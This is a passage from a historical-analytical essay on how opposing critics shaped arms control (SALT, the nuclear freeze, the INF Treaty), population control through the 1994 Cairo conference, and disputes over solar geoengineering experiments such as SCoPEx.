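Alva Myrdal led Sweden's delegation to the disarmament talks in Geneva from 1962 to 1973. In *The Game of Disarmament* (1976), she argued that the superpowers had conspired to keep the arms race going, using half-measures that gave an illusion of progress. The Kirkus Reviews review of the book quotes her calling SALT I "a mutually agreed continuation of the arms race". Time's *Two Disarming Choices* quotes her as saying that the superpowers "were on the same side" at Geneva, working behind the other delegates' backs. In her Nobel lecture, *Disarmament,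 Technology and the Growth in Violence* (Myrdal, 1982), she said that experts had usually put the number of missiles needed for deterrence at around 400, and that every addition beyond that had made the world less stable.

Jackson and Myrdal agreed that SALT I had not stopped the build-up. Jackson wanted tougher terms and new American weapons, while Myrdal wanted both sides to disarm, starting with a gesture of good faith by the United States.

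Myrdal was right that the agreement left plenty of room for more weapons, since it limited missiles but not the number of warheads on each. But that doesn't show that the superpowers would have built less without it. Without limits on missile defences, for example, each might have built more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. Reviewing *The Game of Disarmament* in *Slavic Review*, Kruzel objected that Myrdal ignored conflicts between good aims. A threat of total destruction may make war very unlikely, while smaller arsenals may make it less terrible but more likely. Kruzel also complained that writers on the subject too often treated it as a struggle between light and darkness, when a country's defence policy combines building arms with limiting them.

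### The purge of 1973

Nixon's bargain with Jackson over SALT I fitted both Myrdal's suspicions and Kruzel's description. Raymond Garthoff, a member of the American SALT delegation who lost his place in the purge, described the bargain in a memoir quoted in the blog post *cleaning house* (2010). Jackson would support the SALT agreements and the Trident missile submarine, which he had threatened to kill. In return, Nixon would accept a version of Jackson's amendment demanding equal forces in the next agreement, replace the delegation and weaken the arms control agency. Jackson's state also got a Trident base that the Navy would have preferred to put in California. In this case at least, an arms agreement did not lead the country to relax its defence effort, because the same bargain protected a new weapon.

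Garthoff had reason to resent Jackson, but other records support parts of the story. The log of a meeting between Nixon and Jackson on 13 December 1972, in the Miller Center's *Conversation No. 822-11*, lists Jackson's recommendations on the agency, followed by "elimination" and cuts to its staff and budget. It also lists disloyalty and supporters of George McGovern, Nixon's defeated Democratic opponent. The log records only topics, so it doesn't show who said what or whether Jackson wanted to abolish the agency. An official history by the U.S. Department of Defense confirms that Nixon let Jackson choose the general who represented the military chiefs at the next talks. But Nixon also had his own reasons, since he regarded arms controllers as suspect, according to The Christian Science Monitor.

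The table shows the results. The staff figure comes from *The Christian Science Monitor* and the rest from Luther Carter's "Arms Control Agency" (*Science*, 1973).

| | Before the purge | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $10 million | $6.6 million |
| Spending on contract research | $2 million | $500,000 |
| Staff | never more than 270 | a fifth dismissed |
| Head of the SALT delegation | the agency's director | a diplomat from outside the agency |

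The White House also asked all 15 members of the agency's advisory committee to resign and accepted the resignation of Spurgeon Keeny, who had worked on arms control under four administrations. The budget cut came to $3.4 million while Nixon was asking for $4.2 billion more in military spending, so saving money cannot have been the main reason. William Foster, the agency's first director, told Luther Carter, "I think they are trying to abolish it, by indirection." Military men, some of them recently retired, took senior posts in three of the agency's four bureaus.

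Nothing in these accounts suggests that disarmers contributed to the purge. Myrdal's book came out three years later, and the people Nixon and Jackson discussed as disloyal were doves. Liberals also continued to support the agency. Senator Edmund Muskie put a newspaper column lamenting its "dismantling" into the Congressional Record (Muskie, *Arms Control*, 1973). Liberals in Congress complained that the agency was too timid, but they wanted to strengthen it. According to Clarke, Congress fully restored its funds in 1974, and by October 1975 both houses had voted overwhelmingly for a law to increase its influence, despite intense lobbying by the Pentagon.

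Hawks did not prefer disarmament to the status quo, and disarmers did not prefer a build-up, so the agency won when the question came to Congress, as the example of the hundred votes would predict. Congress could restore the agency's money, but it could not make the president listen to the agency or take back the people he had removed. The agency would probably have lost some influence even without Jackson, because Henry Kissinger, who became Secretary of State in 1973, kept arms control under his own close direction.

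### Warnke and the second SALT treaty

When Jimmy Carter became president in 1977, he chose Paul Warnke, a lawyer who favoured restraint in building weapons, to run the agency and lead the SALT talks. Paul Nitze, a former SALT negotiator and a member of the Committee on the Present Danger, called Warnke's views "screwball". The hearing record (U.S. Senate, 1977) lists Nitze as a witness, along with a speaker for the Coalition for a Democratic Majority, a group of hawkish Democrats. The Senate confirmed Warnke, but 40 senators voted against him as chief negotiator, more than the 34 needed to defeat a treaty, which requires two-thirds of the votes.

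Some doves were disappointed too. In January 1978 a writer for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) found the agency "less than transformed" and noted that Carter had changed few of its posts.

Carter signed the SALT II treaty in June 1979. It set equal ceilings on long-range missiles and bombers, as Jackson had demanded, but Jackson still opposed it, partly because only the Soviet Union would have the largest missiles. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979) criticized Carter's officials for reusing arguments that Nixon's officials had made for SALT I. Senators George McGovern, Mark Hatfield and William Proxmire, who wanted deeper cuts, warned that they might not support the treaty because it allowed both arsenals to grow.

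The two-thirds rule makes a treaty much more vulnerable than an agency to critics on opposite sides. Suppose 64 of 100 senators favour a treaty, 30 hawks think it gives too much away, and 6 disarmers think it permits too many weapons. It fails by three votes, even though its opponents want opposite things. If the disarmers decide that a weak treaty is better than none, it passes with 70. A disarmer who believes, as Myrdal argued, that half-measures prolong the arms race has a reason to vote no, but one who thinks rejection would bring a faster build-up should vote yes.

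Senators never had to make that choice, because Carter asked the Senate to put SALT II aside after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Hawks had already weakened the treaty's prospects, and the invasion ended them, so SALT II is poor evidence that disarmers can block a treaty. Both governments still said they would respect its limits, and they broadly did for several years.

### The nuclear freeze

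The hawks took over in 1981. By November, the new administration included 32 members of the Committee on the Present Danger, among them Reagan, according to Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*. Eugene Rostow, one of the Committee's founders, became head of the arms control agency and said his first task was to reassess the role of arms agreements. Reagan's officials wanted to rebuild the American arsenal before they negotiated.

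Their talk of nuclear war frightened many people. The Arms Control Association's *Freeze! The Grassroots Movement to Halt the Arms Race* cites a Gallup poll from that September in which 70% of Americans thought nuclear war was a real possibility. Millions supported a "freeze", under which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. This went further than the SALT agreements but would have left existing arsenals in place. Myrdal supported it as a first step towards disarmament. In Western Europe, huge crowds protested against American plans to deploy new cruise and Pershing missiles there in late 1983, and against the Soviet SS-20 missiles already facing them.

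The movement may have had a radical flank effect, in which radicals change the standing of moderates. Reagan charged in November 1982 that Soviet agents had instigated it, and the movement could have discredited everyone who wanted limits on weapons. Two historians of the protests think the movement had the opposite effect.

Jeffrey Knopf reviewed his earlier research in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (Knopf, 2018). He found that protest can force arms control onto a government's agenda but has little influence over the details once serious negotiations begin. Protest in the 1950s had led President Eisenhower to prioritise a nuclear test ban, which was not his preferred idea. The freeze never became policy, but the campaign for it made Reagan open talks sooner than he had planned. Knopf had been a student organiser for the freeze, though he concluded that the campaign achieved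 much less than it asked for.

Lawrence Wittner goes further, and his best evidence comes from Reagan's own officials, who had opposed the movement and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its influence. Robert McFarlane, later the national security adviser, led an interagency group to answer the freeze campaign. He told its members and their deputies to make at least four public appearances each within 30 days, and the effort lasted about a year. Reagan began to say that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The conservative campaigner Terry Dolan complained that the peace movement had "co-opted the administration".

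The pressure also reached Reagan through Congress, which funded only 50 of the 200 MX missiles he wanted. In December 1982 it withheld money for producing the missile. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, called this the first time a modern president had lost a vote on an important weapons appropriation. According to Wittner, senators who agreed to fund a smaller number wanted a serious commitment to negotiation in return. Reagan therefore had to offer arms talks to win votes for a missile, whereas Nixon, by Garthoff's account, had weakened the arms control agency partly to win Jackson's support for a submarine.

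These bargains helped the moderates inside the government. George Shultz, Secretary of State from 1982, could tell Reagan that neither Congress nor the European allies would accept new missiles without reasonable proposals for limiting them. Nitze, who had fiercely attacked Warnke, was now the chief negotiator on missiles in Europe. During a walk in the woods in 1982, he and his Soviet counterpart worked out a compromise, which later collapsed. Still, most of this evidence concerns fear of losing votes, money and allies. A stricter test of the radical flank effect would be to find senators who supported arms talks because talks seemed milder than the freeze, and the bargain over the MX comes close to such a case.

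### Who brought about the INF Treaty?

In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished their countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. George H. W. Bush, Reagan's vice-president and successor, later gave the hawks' explanation, saying that the government "didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd" and had relied instead on "peace through strength".

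A good argument supports Bush's explanation. The protesters failed to stop the American missiles, which began arriving in Europe in late 1983, and the Soviet Union walked out of the talks. If the protesters had succeeded, the United States would have had far less to trade for the SS-20s four years later.

But the American offer that became the treaty owed much to the protesters. In November 1981 Reagan had proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would deploy no new missiles if the Soviet Union removed its own. Thomas Graham, a former arms control official, told Wittner that the administration chose this offer to make the talks fail. Others denied it, but all of them linked the proposal to anti-nuclear opinion. On the night of the announcement, Richard Burt, a State Department official, joked to a European campaigner that the idea came from the movement's banners, which read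 "No Cruise, No Pershing, No SS-20".

The Soviet Union did not accept the idea until Gorbachev was in charge. He took power in 1985, after the largest demonstrations were over, and Reagan, who had made no progress with Gorbachev's predecessors, soon began to make some. In February 1987 Gorbachev agreed to negotiate about missiles in Europe separately from Reagan's plan for missile defences in space. Protesters may have influenced this decision too. According to notes from a meeting of the Soviet leadership, Gorbachev called it a response to "the state of public opinion around the world", and Wittner says he was following the advice of anti-nuclear activists. But Gorbachev had other reasons to want an agreement, including a weak economy, and he may have cited world opinion to make a concession sound clever to his colleagues. Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* examines activists' influence on the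 Soviet side at length and argues that their efforts mattered.

Reagan's own views are another reason not to give protesters most of the credit. He hated nuclear weapons, and in January 1984, against his officials' advice, he gave a speech calling for a world without them. Two years later he dismayed his national security staff by welcoming Gorbachev's plan to abolish them. Knopf thinks the freeze may have brought out a hostility to nuclear weapons that Reagan already felt. That is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can observe what Reagan would have done without the protests.

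Protest therefore explains the early start of the talks and the content of the American offer better than it explains the agreement. A different Soviet leader might have refused the zero option indefinitely, and a different president might have withdrawn it once Gorbachev accepted. But the protests had made withdrawing it politically risky. Shultz recalled that reversing the offer after years of defending it in public would have been "political dynamite".

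Hawks were furious about the treaty. The Conservative Caucus, a campaign group, bought advertisements calling it appeasement, and Shultz told Reagan that the real opposition was all Republican. The Senate still approved it in May 1988 by 93 votes to 5. Reagan's reputation as a hawk must have helped, but the terms also offered something to both groups. Eliminating the missiles on both sides gave hawks the equality that Jackson had demanded, and the Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles while the United States destroyed 846. Disarmers got actual reductions. The two groups' demands generally conflicted but happened to be compatible for this class of weapon.

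### The agency and its experts

The agency gained little from the revival of arms control. Reagan dismissed Rostow in January 1983, and Shultz told his deputy to give the agency's acting head "day-to-day policy guidance", according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. In 1986 Gerard Smith, the former director who had led the SALT I talks, told The Christian Science Monitor that the agency's influence over the previous four years had been "nil, maybe negative", and blamed the arms control "heretics" in charge of it. Hawks had no need to abolish the agency because they could run it themselves. It outlasted the Cold War, but the State Department absorbed it in 1999.

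The specialists could work elsewhere. Foster became chairman of the Arms Control Association, a private group that promotes arms control agreements. Keeny, whom Nixon's White House had pushed out in 1973, returned to the agency as deputy director under Carter and later ran the Association. Their ideas also spread abroad. *The emergence of cooperation*, a study of how nuclear arms control became an international practice, credits an American community of experts with a key role in creating an understanding that both superpowers came to share.

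## Population control and family planning

Hawks and disarmers wanted opposite things from arms control, but the religious right and feminists shared an objection to population control. Both opposed governments pressing poor people to have fewer children, though they disagreed on other issues, above all contraception and abortion. In 1994 more than 160 governments rejected such pressure. The organisations that had promoted it survived, largely by joining forces with some of their critics.

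Population control was a movement of demographers, philanthropists and officials who tried to slow the growth of the world's population, especially from the 1950s to the 1980s. Its main method was family planning, which helps people decide how many children to have and when. The historian Matthew Connelly described the movement's abuses in his book *Fatal Misconception* (2008) and in a Wilson Quarterly essay, *How did the ‘population control’ movement go so terribly wrong?* (2008). *Feminists and neo-Malthusians*, by the demographers Hodgson and Watkins (1997), traces the movement's shifting relations with American feminists.

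### Why experts wanted fewer births

After the Second World War, cheap public health measures cut death rates in poor countries while birth rates stayed high. American demographers feared that the resulting population growth would keep these countries from industrialising. If an economy grows by 4% a year and its population by 3%, income per person takes about 72 years to double. If the population grows by only 1%, it takes about 24. This assumes that the economy would grow just as fast with fewer people, which some critics later disputed.

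The demographers also believed, from the history of Europe, that birth rates fall only after a country industrialises, so population growth seemed to block the industrialisation that would end it. Supporters of birth control clinics argued that birth rates could fall before then, because many women already wanted fewer children and lacked only the means.

John D. Rockefeller 3rd founded the Population Council in 1952, and the Ford Foundation began paying for similar work that year. By 1961 they had funded the creation of seven university programmes in demography. According to Hodgson and Watkins, the foundations had a standard procedure for winning over a poor country. They paid for its students to learn demography in the United States, surveyed its people to show that they wanted contraception, and helped open a few clinics as a model for a national programme.

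In 1969 Congress gave the US Agency for International Development (USAID) $50 million for family planning, twenty times as much as three years earlier. It doubled the sum in 1971, although the agency's head had complained that he could not possibly spend the first $50 million. Fear that hungry people would turn to communism had helped win this support, as had Paul Ehrlich's bestseller *The Population Bomb* (1968), which predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve. Much of the American money went through the UN Fund for Population Activities, now the UN Population Fund, partly because aid from the UN looked less like imperialism.

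Donors wanted results they could count. The economist Stephen Enke calculated that paying poor people to accept sterilisation or an intrauterine device (IUD) would do 250 times as much for development as other aid. One of his studies reached President Lyndon Johnson in 1965 and, by Connelly's account, persuaded him to withhold food from India despite the threat of famine. India then agreed to pay people who accepted either method. Other programmes set targets for birth rates or for the number of "acceptors". By 1977 seven of them, including Egypt's and South Korea's, paid staff according to how many IUDs they inserted.

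Ehrlich and the demographer Kingsley Davis wanted to go further and penalise large families. The movement's leaders rejected this, partly on principle and partly because talk of compulsion would frighten the politicians they were trying to persuade.

### Critics with little in common

The Catholic Church opposed contraception itself. At a UN conference in Rome in 1954, Catholic and communist delegates together prevented any discussion of action to limit births.

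At the UN conference in Bucharest in 1974, many governments of poor countries objected to the order of priorities, arguing that "development is the best contraceptive" and asking for more economic aid. Rockefeller publicly came round to their view. The conference also declared that couples have a right to decide "freely and responsibly" how many children to have. Few family planners minded, since talk of rights helped them answer the charge of imperialism. But as Hodgson and Watkins point out, if the choice belongs to the couple, a government has less justification for trying to change it for the nation's benefit.

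The economist Julian Simon attacked the demographers' reasoning, arguing in 1977 that population growth could stimulate an economy. The statistics of the time showed no clear link between faster population growth and slower growth in income per person. A National Research Council report in 1986 further weakened the economic case for population programmes. Later research, however, found that countries with faster population growth did have slower growth in income per person during the 1980s.

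Feminists on the left said the movement had inherited the aims of eugenics, and the two did have historical ties. Margaret Sanger, who founded the American birth control movement, allied herself with eugenicists in the 1920s, and the American Eugenics Society endorsed her campaign in 1933. The Population Association of America, the demographers' professional body, also dates from the early 1930s, near the peak of the eugenics movement (Iceland, 2026, *Why has low fertility become a polarized issue?*). In 1974 the historian Linda Gordon argued that post-war population experts were eugenicists who had softened their language and turned their attention abroad.

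The charge had little effect at first. Hodgson and Watkins found almost no response to it from the movement, and neither remembered hearing of it while training as a demographer in the 1970s. They also think Gordon's account leaves out too much. Sanger sincerely believed that smaller families would reduce poverty, and fear of overpopulation had a history of its own.

As with the eugenics charge against AI safety, the movement's origins alone could not show what its later supporters believed, but here critics could also point to similar practices. In 1926 Sanger had proposed paying "unfit" parents who agreed to sterilisation, and forty years later governments were paying poor people to accept it. Connelly thinks eugenics influenced the movement's ideas too. Researchers had long known that women with schooling and jobs have fewer children, but he says few population controllers wanted to hear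 it, partly because eugenicists saw low birth rates among the educated as a problem to overcome. Impatience may explain the neglect just as well, since educating a generation of girls takes much longer than fitting IUDs.

### Sterilisation in India, 1975 to 1977

In June 1975 the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, suspended the constitution and imprisoned more than 100,000 opponents. Her son Sanjay took charge of population control. Williams argues in *Storming the Citadels of Poverty* that the government saw family planning as a technical solution to poverty. In the first financial year of the Emergency, doctors carried out 2.6 million sterilisations, slightly more than the target. In the second year the target was much higher, and doctors carried out 8.1 million, almost twice the target. The figures for the second year come from *Data on Sterilization* (2025), in which India's Ministry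 of Home Affairs reproduces the findings of an official inquiry, the Shah Commission.

| 1976–77 | Target | Sterilisations | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 4,255,500 | 8,132,209 | 191% |
| Delhi | 29,000 | 138,517 | 478% |
| Madhya Pradesh | 267,500 | 1,001,000 | 374% |
| Kerala | 222,500 | 206,600 | 93% |

The commission also received 548 complaints that officials had sterilised unmarried people, and reports of 1,774 deaths. Nobody knows how many of the operations were forced. In 2025 a member of parliament asked the ministry whether its records distinguished voluntary from coerced sterilisations, and the answer gave no breakdown. Officials also used varying degrees of pressure short of physical force. They demolished slums and told displaced residents that they could build new homes only if they accepted sterilisation. In several towns, police and soldiers fired on crowds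 to keep the sterilisation camps open.

Foreign donors knew about the coercion. A Swedish official acknowledged that stories of young men dragged to the camps were true in far too many cases. Yet Sweden, the World Bank and the International Planned Parenthood Federation (IPPF) decided to increase their funding. Robert McNamara, the World Bank's president, flew to Delhi to offer support and wrote that India was at last moving to "effectively address its population problem".

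Voters removed Gandhi's Congress Party in 1977, after thirty years in power. According to The Wilson Quarterly, the party lost 141 of 142 seats in the states where sterilisations had risen most. The government had also jailed its opponents, so anger about sterilisation was not the only reason to vote against it. But the sterilisation campaign gave all the critics strong, recent evidence about what the movement's donors had supported.

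### Mexico City, 1984

Conservatives in the United States gained influence before feminists did. A 1973 law already restricted the use of foreign aid for abortion. At the next UN population conference, in Mexico City in 1984, Ronald Reagan's delegation called population growth "a neutral phenomenon" and blamed poverty mainly on state control of economies. The United States stopped funding family planning by foreign organisations that also provided abortions. It also ended its funding for the UN Fund and the IPPF, which had assisted China's one-child policy. Some officials forced women to have abortions under that policy.

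Senderowicz and Nandagiri (2025) observe in *Thirty years of 'strange bedmates'* that opposition to coercion in family planning came from conservatives before it became explicitly feminist. However, Gordon and others began attacking population control from the left in the early 1970s.

USAID protected its budget by keeping its programmes away from abortion and describing them as health care for mothers and children. Some feminists welcomed the change. The scholar Ruth Dixon-Mueller wrote in 1987 that it offered a promising basis for stressing clients' needs and informed choice, although she and her colleagues objected strongly to Reagan's policy on abortion. For a few years, both sets of critics pushed the agency away from demographic targets.

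### How feminists and family planners became allies

Reagan's hostility left family planners short of allies, but it did not by itself unite them with feminists, who had different aims. Family planners worried about costs and birth rates, and saw abortion as an expensive way to reduce births. Feminists distrusted the long-lasting contraceptives that family planners preferred. Still, Joan Dunlop, who led the International Women's Health Coalition, said in the 1980s that liberals in the population establishment were looking for feminist allies, and called this "an historic opening". The Coalition had begun with a grant from an organisation concerned about population growth.

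Dunlop and her colleague Adrienne Germain spent years drafting a policy both groups could accept. A calculation by Steven Sinding helped them. Sinding, a former USAID population director who later co-wrote *Making the Case for U.S. International Family Planning Assistance* with four other former directors, was by then at the Rockefeller Foundation. He compared governments' targets with the number of children women told survey interviewers they wanted, and concluded that every country would reach its target if women could have that number. If he was right, officials could drop the targets, pressure no one, and still expect birth rates to fall.

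The bargain gave feminists access to the family planners' money and clinics, which they wanted to use for a much wider range of health care. Family planners gained a defence against the charge of coercion and the support of some of their fiercest critics. When more than 200 feminist activists met in Rio de Janeiro in January 1994, a significant number opposed population policies as inherently coercive, but the group agreed to present a united front.

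At the UN conference in Cairo that September, governments rejected demographic targets, incentives and penalties. Their programme called for reproductive health care, education for women and each person's freedom to decide about having children, though it still described slower population growth as beneficial. The two new allies hardly quarrelled, because they were occupied with opposing the Vatican delegation over abortion.

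Historians and social scientists disagree about who won. Pritchett (2008), in *Swimming?*, a reply to Connelly, describes Cairo as the moment when supporters of women's rights no longer needed the eugenicists and the prophets of overpopulation and got rid of them. That fits the text of the agreement better than it fits the funding, because feminists still needed money from the population organisations. Senderowicz and Nandagiri think the population controllers stayed and adopted feminist language. They also give more credit to feminists from poor countries than Hodgson and Watkins do, who concentrate on Americans.

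### Did the critics form a joint majority?

By 1994 there were three main groups, and any two agreed on something. The table simplifies their positions before the Cairo compromise.

| Question | Family planners | Feminists | Vatican and US conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| May a state press people to have fewer children? | Many said yes | No | No |
| Should aid pay for modern contraception? | Yes | Yes | The Vatican said no; Reagan's government paid for some |
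| Should women have access to abortion? | Many said yes, but few campaigned for it | Yes | No |
| Is population growth a major cause of poverty? | Yes | Many doubted it | Reagan's government said no |

On the first question, the critics could have formed a majority together against the family planners, but they agreed only on ending the pressure. Feminists wanted to replace the targets with more services, including abortion, while the Vatican wanted fewer services.

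The family planners broke the deadlock by giving up targets, which left them and the feminists in agreement on contraception and able to outvote the Vatican. Critics from both sides had made targets hard to defend, but the alliance with the feminists decided the outcome. To form it, the family planners had to accept much of the feminists' criticism.

Their opponents could still use their evidence. In 2008 the anti-abortion group C-Fam drew on Connelly's book in *New Book Cites US and UN-Manufactured Scares over Population Growth*, listing quotas, shoddy vasectomies and defective IUDs. Connelly, however, regrets that tens of millions of women still lack access to birth control and safe abortion. The Catholic magazine First Things complained in *The Population Bomb* that he condemned the Church along with the population controllers.

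### Money after Cairo

Hodgson and Watkins thought that the alliance was fragile and that feminists' commitment to abortion rights might hurt family planners. In January 1996 opponents of abortion in the House of Representatives cut USAID's family planning budget for the year to 14% of the previous year's spending. The restrictions eased after that November's elections. But conservatives had also cut funds in the 1980s, before the alliance existed, so the alliance cannot have caused all of this hostility.

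Aid did not recover its earlier momentum. The $50 million of 1969 was worth about $275 million in 2008 prices, and the doubled budget of 1971 about $500 million. In 2008 the United States gave somewhat more than $400 million. PPD Africa's *Bongaarts and Sinding on International Family Planning Programs* (2009) reports that international funding had fallen by 30% since the mid-1990s. Bongaarts and Sinding blamed donor fatigue, the Bush administration and the Vatican. Some demographers blamed the Cairo conference for spreading attention over too many kinds of health care. The end of the Cold War and falling birth rates had also removed two of the donors' original reasons for giving, and would probably have reduced funding under any policy.

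The prediction that the alliance would not survive a change in circumstances was wrong. Thirty years later, Senderowicz and Nandagiri found it almost impossible to tell the language of feminist organisations from that of former population control organisations. Hodgson and Watkins had foreseen one way this could happen, with officials in poor countries renaming their programmes to please donors.

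### What the critics got right

The critics were right that targets harmed patients and produced bad data. A 1971 government study in the Indian state of Maharashtra found that almost 58% of women had pain after receiving an IUD and 43% had severe bleeding. Some workers in Bihar wiped the inserter on their saris between patients instead of sterilising it. When Peace Corps volunteers reported this, Ford Foundation consultants told them to concentrate on the targets. In Uttar Pradesh, officials falsified the ages of men who had vasectomies, almost half of whom were over 50. These operations counted towards the target but probably prevented few births.

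The Cairo conference changed which policies donors and governments could openly defend. India abolished its national quotas for particular contraceptive methods in 1996, though it left states free to set their own. Sterilisation camps continued, and more than a dozen women died after one in Chhattisgarh in 2014, as Gulf News' *A population control policy stuck in the past* reported. An international initiative launched in 2012 aimed to add 120 million users of modern contraceptives by 2020, and studies in some participating countries found health workers reluctant to remove implants when women asked. A target for users is milder than a quota for sterilisations, but it still gives staff a reason to count a woman who wants to stop as a failure.

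Some of the criticism was unsound. Feminists argued at Cairo that lasting low fertility requires equality for women, but demographers know of many countries where birth rates fell without it. The demographer McQuillan (2010), in *Fatal Misconception*, accepts that the abuses were shameful and that his profession was often complicit, but says Connelly judges with hindsight. In the 1950s and 1960s each new projection of population growth soon proved too low, so officials had good reason to worry. Bourbonnais (2025), in *The Gospel of Family Planning*, focuses on the nurses, fieldworkers and volunteers who did most of the work rather than the leaders.

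Researchers still disagree about how much the programmes achieved. Connelly's essay credits them with at most about a quarter of the worldwide fall in fertility since the 1950s. Seligman (2008), in *A New Lens on a Familiar Question*, discusses a much lower figure from Connelly's book, which says that family planning explains less than 5% of fertility levels in developing countries. The two figures measure different things. A programme could explain little of why fertility is higher in Nigeria than in Thailand and still have sped up the decline in both.

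### Why demography survived

Academic demography lost some of its funders but kept its place in universities. The Rockefeller and Ford foundations cut their spending on population in the decade after Bucharest. Sterilisation camps could be stopped without closing university departments, and most critics did not ask for closures. Some critics needed demographers' findings. The evidence that educated women have fewer children supported the feminists' case at Cairo, as did Sinding's survey analysis.

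Demographers had also been separating themselves from activists for decades. Scientists soon took control of the Population Association, and eugenics lost credibility with the rise of Nazism. Later, most demographers did not support compulsion. Iceland writes that they adopted the language of choice, rights and empowerment after the Cairo conference.

That adaptation may have made low fertility harder to discuss. Most countries now have too few births to keep their populations steady without immigration, and many of the people calling for more births are conservatives. Iceland used language models to classify the abstracts of articles on fertility in eight leading journals from 1947 to 2025. Most had no moral framing. Of those that did, 83% stressed social justice, such as protecting women and other vulnerable groups, and 17% stressed social order. He suggests that this helps to explain why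 demographers have said less about low fertility than their predecessors said about high fertility. But abstracts cannot show why people keep quiet, and demographers have other reasons for caution, including the poor record of long-range forecasts and perhaps, after what happened in India, a reluctance to tell women how many children to have.

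## Solar geoengineering research

Critics of population control agreed that governments should stop pressing people to have fewer children, but disagreed about what should come next. Critics of solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, can agree on a ban. Environmental and indigenous groups want to ban outdoor experiments because they fear that the technology is dangerous and that it would weaken efforts to cut emissions. Many conservatives want a ban because they think someone is already spraying the sky, or soon will be, without their consent.

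### Reflecting sunlight

The best-known method, stratospheric aerosol injection, would use aircraft to spread fine particles in the stratosphere, which begins about 10 km up at the poles and 18 km up near the equator. Legal Planet's *The Politics of Geoengineering Are Getting Stranger*, a post on an environmental law blog that favours research, says the particles would reflect about 1% of incoming sunlight. Another method, marine cloud brightening, would spray sea salt into low clouds over the ocean to make them more reflective. Its effects would be more regional.

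Volcanoes show that particles can cool the planet. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put about 20 million tons of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2025) estimates that this lowered temperatures by about 0.3°C for a couple of years. *The Case Against Blanket Bans* (Hester and Segall, 2026) puts the cooling at roughly 0.5°C.

The particles fall out of the air in a year or so, while carbon dioxide stays for thousands of years, so someone would have to keep replacing the particles to maintain the cooling. If they were offsetting a degree of warming and the flights stopped, most of that degree would return within a few years, leaving farmers and wildlife little time to adapt. Researchers call this termination shock. The particles could also damage the ozone layer and change rainfall, and they would not stop carbon dioxide from making the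 oceans more acidic.

Nobody is doing solar geoengineering on a scale that could affect the climate, and most of what scientists know about it comes from computer models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research* cites a non-profit's list of only 14 outdoor experiments between 2008 and 2028, including cancelled and future ones. Researchers have completed three of them. A two-person company called Make Sunsets releases balloons that each carry up to a kilogram or two of sulphur dioxide, and sells "cooling credits" to pay for them. The company would need about ten billion balloons to match the sulphur dioxide released by the eruption of Mount Pinatubo.

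Releases this small pose no physical danger, so the dispute is about what they lead to. Supporters say that without outdoor tests nobody can check whether the models correctly predict how the particles behave, and that a government facing a climate emergency would have to decide without knowing this. Opponents think each test makes a larger one seem more normal.

### The Saami Council's letter

Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) became the main test of these arguments. The researchers planned to release calcium carbonate and other substances about 20 km up and study how the particles behaved. After their plans for flights over the United States failed, partly because of indigenous opposition, they arranged to fly from Kiruna, in the Saami homeland in northern Sweden. The first flight would only test the equipment.

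In February 2021 the Saami Council and three Swedish environmental groups asked the advisory committee to cancel the project. Their letter, *Regarding SCoPEx plans for test flights at the Swedish Space Corporation* (Saami Council, 2021), warns of catastrophic risks, including termination shock, but much of it is about who should decide. Almost all the committee's members were from the United States, and none were Swedish. As far as the signatories knew, nobody had consulted the Saami or the Swedish government.

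The researchers had argued that no single project should have to settle whether geoengineering is ethical or who should control it. The signatories answered that these questions had to be settled first. Both positions have a weakness. The letter demanded "full, global consensus" before research, a condition that almost no research could meet. But if no project has to settle the large questions, scientists could develop the technology one harmless experiment at a time without anyone settling them.

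In a petition later that year, *Support the Indigenous peoples voices call on Harvard*, the Saami Council accepted that the test itself might have little or no effect. It objected to the test as a first step towards making the technology legitimate, and to people acting as masters of nature. By then the Swedish Space Corporation and Harvard had called off the flight. Harvard ended the project in 2024 without releasing any particles.

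### The call for a non-use agreement

In January 2022 a group of scholars proposed an international agreement not to use solar geoengineering. The open letter *We Call for an International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering* asks governments to stop funding development of the technology, ban outdoor experiments, refuse patents, promise not to use the technology and oppose its acceptance in international bodies. By April 2026 more than 545 academics had signed the letter and more than 2,000 organisations had endorsed it, according to the website of the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement campaign.

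The scholars' main argument is about power. Biermann, Oomen and colleagues point out in *Solar geoengineering* that somebody would have to choose how much to cool the planet, for how long and from where, and that each choice would affect countries differently. They think fairness would require giving the most vulnerable countries a veto. They see no sign that the United States or Russia would accept this, and no existing institution that could enforce a decision against either country.

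This is a strong argument against deploying the technology, but a weaker one against studying it. Biermann and colleagues note that aerosol injection may be cheap enough for a few countries to do alone, and a non-use agreement would bind only the governments that signed it. If another country went ahead, the signatories would want to know how the particles were affecting their harvests, but they would have stopped funding some of the research that could help them find out. The scholars reply that general climate research would continue, and that bans on biological and chemical weapons have not held back biology or chemistry. But those bans allow governments to study defences, and it is unclear how much equivalent work the proposed agreement would permit.

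Environmentalists do not all agree with the campaign. Climate Action Network International, a coalition of environmental groups, came out against solar geoengineering in 2019. The Natural Resources Defense Council, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists dissented, in part because they wanted responsible research to continue.

### Does a second remedy weaken the first?

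Critics on the left also fear that the prospect of cooling the planet artificially will weaken efforts to cut emissions. Environmental groups wrote in Geoengineering Monitor's *Letter to the Swedish Government on Planned SCoPEx Test Flight* that steps towards deployment risked "distracting the world" from reducing greenhouse gases. Many researchers call this moral hazard, an insurance term for people taking less care once they are protected from the consequences. "Crowding out" is a more accurate term, because discussing solar geoengineering does not in itself protect anyone.

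Several experiments have looked for crowding out in individuals, and they mostly find either no effect or the opposite one.

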